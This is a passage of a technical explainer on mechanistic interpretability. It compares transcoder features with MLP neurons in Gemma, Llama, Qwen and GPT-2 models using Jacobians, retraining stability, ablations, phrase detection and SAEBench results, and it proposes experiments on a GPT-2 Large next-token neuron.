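The first test compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in their input, because two functions can give the same output by different means. A toy problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, uses the absolute value of x, which two ReLU neurons compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose a transcoder for this network had a feature that outputs 3 whenever x is close to 3. Its output would be correct at x = 3, but if x rose slightly, the network's output would rise and the feature's would stay at 3.

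For a real layer, the responses form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was just as high using the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 using all the other features together.

This test somewhat favours neuron features. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron's two directions automatically reproduces one term. But a feature that combined several neurons should also reproduce part of the sum, so the other features' low score is still informative. Even the whole transcoder scores only 0.3. In late layers, an equal number of the most active neurons score 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. However, the test covers only tiny changes, and activation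 patching often makes large ones.

The second test is whether a feature reappears when researchers train the transcoder again from different random weights. With TopK and 262,144 features, about 20,400 features had a close match in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. This means 89% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3% of the others.

The JumpReLU result is very different. With the same dictionary size, about 67,000 features reappeared, but only about 13,000 features were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features didn't match a neuron. The paper doesn't explain these, although most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU. They are the main reason to doubt that only neuron features match stable structure in the MLP.

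The third test measures how far features move from their random starting directions during training. In a TopK transcoder, the input directions of neuron features ended almost perpendicular to their starting directions. The other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 with theirs, which suggests that training left them partly arbitrary. But in the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were ever active moved far, whether or not they matched a neuron.

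The second and third tests also overlap, because a feature that keeps much of its random starting direction is very unlikely to reappear in a run with a different start. When the researchers instead set the starting input directions to those of neurons, the share of features with an input similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. Training mostly preserved the initial alignment, so a high share in such a transcoder wouldn't show that training had aligned the features with neurons.

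A study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B provides a causal check. Earlier work had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for addition, and zeroing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, of which 63 closely match neurons and 24 match less well. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider the 24 artifacts.

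But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. If the 24 did nothing, this should have lowered accuracy about as much as removing only the 63. The larger drop suggests that the two groups partly back each other up, like the redundant neurons in Yavuz's experiments.

### Where learned features are clearer

Transcoder features represent specific phrases much better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best detected each phrase. They then checked whether the text on which that unit was most active contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B, but almost never for neurons.

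Neurons had nevertheless seemed good at detecting the phrases, with a mean AUROC of 0.988. Half of the test texts contained the phrase and the rest contained only one of its words, so a neuron could separate the two groups well even if it responded much more strongly to something that wasn't in the test. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that a unit represents the phrase.

The size of the gap depends on the transcoder. For one transcoder in Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7%, but it fell to 2.6% when the transcoder was trained without a method that makes smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own. The test also covers only early layers, where few features match neurons.

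On 113 broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or computer code, the best single neuron usually detected the property better than the best single feature. Neurons did better on average for all nine pairs of model and dictionary, and on 70 to 87 of the individual tasks for each pair.

Another test measured whether a unit's activations have a consistent meaning. A language model received ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had to identify which of the two units a new excerpt activates. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

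Neuron 5039 in that layer, for example, responds to "red" but also to "transparent". When the model translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active together with one for colours and one for words that sound like "red" or "ted". One transcoder had features whose top examples contained only the word "red". The output direction of one of these features has a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' output weights, and 0.73 to those of neuron 5039 alone. Features like this are the best argument for fitting directions, because they recombine the model's neurons into something easier to understand.

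### Imitating the model with its strongest neurons

Transcoders are also better at reconstructing an MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with a pruned MLP, which keeps only the 50 or so most active neurons at each position and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLPs' error was larger than the variance of the output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. With the pruned MLPs, the model's predictions were also far off.

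The researchers improved the predictions with a small correction, multiplying each layer's pruned output by a trained matrix and adding a constant. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction was still worse. The same happened in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

One matrix can replace thousands of missing neurons, perhaps because much of what they add is predictable from the neurons that remain. Suppose the strongest neurons add 6 in some direction, and the weaker ones usually add another 2 at the same time. Pruning the weaker ones reduces the total from 8 to 6, and multiplying by 4/3 restores it. The matrix is the same for every text, so applying it amounts to adjusting each neuron's output weights. The model still computes the neurons' activations from its input.

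As with sparse autoencoders, a transcoder with better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better predictions. Suppose an MLP outputs (2, 10) and later layers don't use the second number. A transcoder that outputs (2, 4) instead has a squared error of 36 but leaves the prediction unchanged. One that outputs (1, 10) has an error of only 1 but changes the prediction. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore not affect what the model does next.

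The comparison isn't quite fair to the transcoders, because the neurons' correction was learned partly from the model's predictions, which standard transcoder training doesn't use. Training the same kind of matrix for the transcoders' output would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the correction. In circuits with 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders still accounted for more of the computation than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

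### Neurons on a standard benchmark

A year earlier, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had scored neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests for learned features. They treated each neuron as if it were a feature, and also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons at each position. Arora and colleagues later argued that every new dictionary method should include a comparison with neurons. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

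| Test | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 |

The first row fits the later finding that ignoring weak activations made neurons almost as easy to describe as learned features. But answering "inactive" every time would score 0.86, because, according to the paper, only two of the 14 texts in each test activate the unit. A model with random weights scored 0.679 on this test and 0.798 on detecting concepts, which means much of each score doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

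Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features offer little advantage. That conclusion is reasonable for most of the table, but learned features did clearly better at removing misleading correlations, such as the one between gender and profession. The researchers give this test less weight because its results vary a lot with the number of features removed.

Transcoders also did better in the paper's human ratings than its title suggests. One of the researchers rated 50 random units of each kind without knowing which kind each one was, and could interpret 14 of the neurons, 18 when only the top ten activations at each position counted, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoders' lead came from features for surface patterns, such as particular words. For broader concepts, the counts ranged only from 8 to 11.

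Ye and colleagues also found much less overlap than Shabalin and Piotrowski did. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features had an output direction with a similarity above 0.9 to that of any neuron, and 66% had none above 0.3. The two results are compatible, though, because Ye and colleagues measured a share of the dictionary rather than of activations, and used a much stricter threshold. They also compared only output directions, and don't seem to have allowed for neurons with negative activations, which write in the opposite direction.

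### What this suggests for GPT-2 Large

Neither study looked for neuron features in a GPT-2 model, but in newer models these features are usually most common in the late layers. The known next-token neurons of GPT-2 Large are in its last eight layers. If GPT-2 Large follows the same pattern, a transcoder trained on one of those layers would probably contain near-copies of many next-token neurons.

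Neuron 892 might still not be among them, since it is strongly active at only about one position in several thousand. In a transcoder for a newer Qwen model, the features that were copies of neurons tended to be active often. But with a large enough dictionary, 93% of the neurons in one Gemma layer had at least one feature with a similar output direction. A large dictionary might also split neuron 892's role, with one feature for "an" before fruit and another for "an" before professions.

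A transcoder feature that copied neuron 892 would be nearly the same unit as the neuron, so training the transcoder would have added little in this case. But the copy wouldn't prove that the neuron has only one meaning. In Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder feature that copies neuron 5039 also responds to both "red" and "transparent".

GPT-2 Small would be an easy place to start because Dunefsky and colleagues have already released transcoders for it. Comparing the transcoders' features with the model's neurons requires only the weights, and would show whether neuron features become more common in the later layers of an ungated model. For GPT-2 Large, someone could train two transcoders on layer 31 from different random initial weights, then check whether both contain a feature that matches neuron 892.
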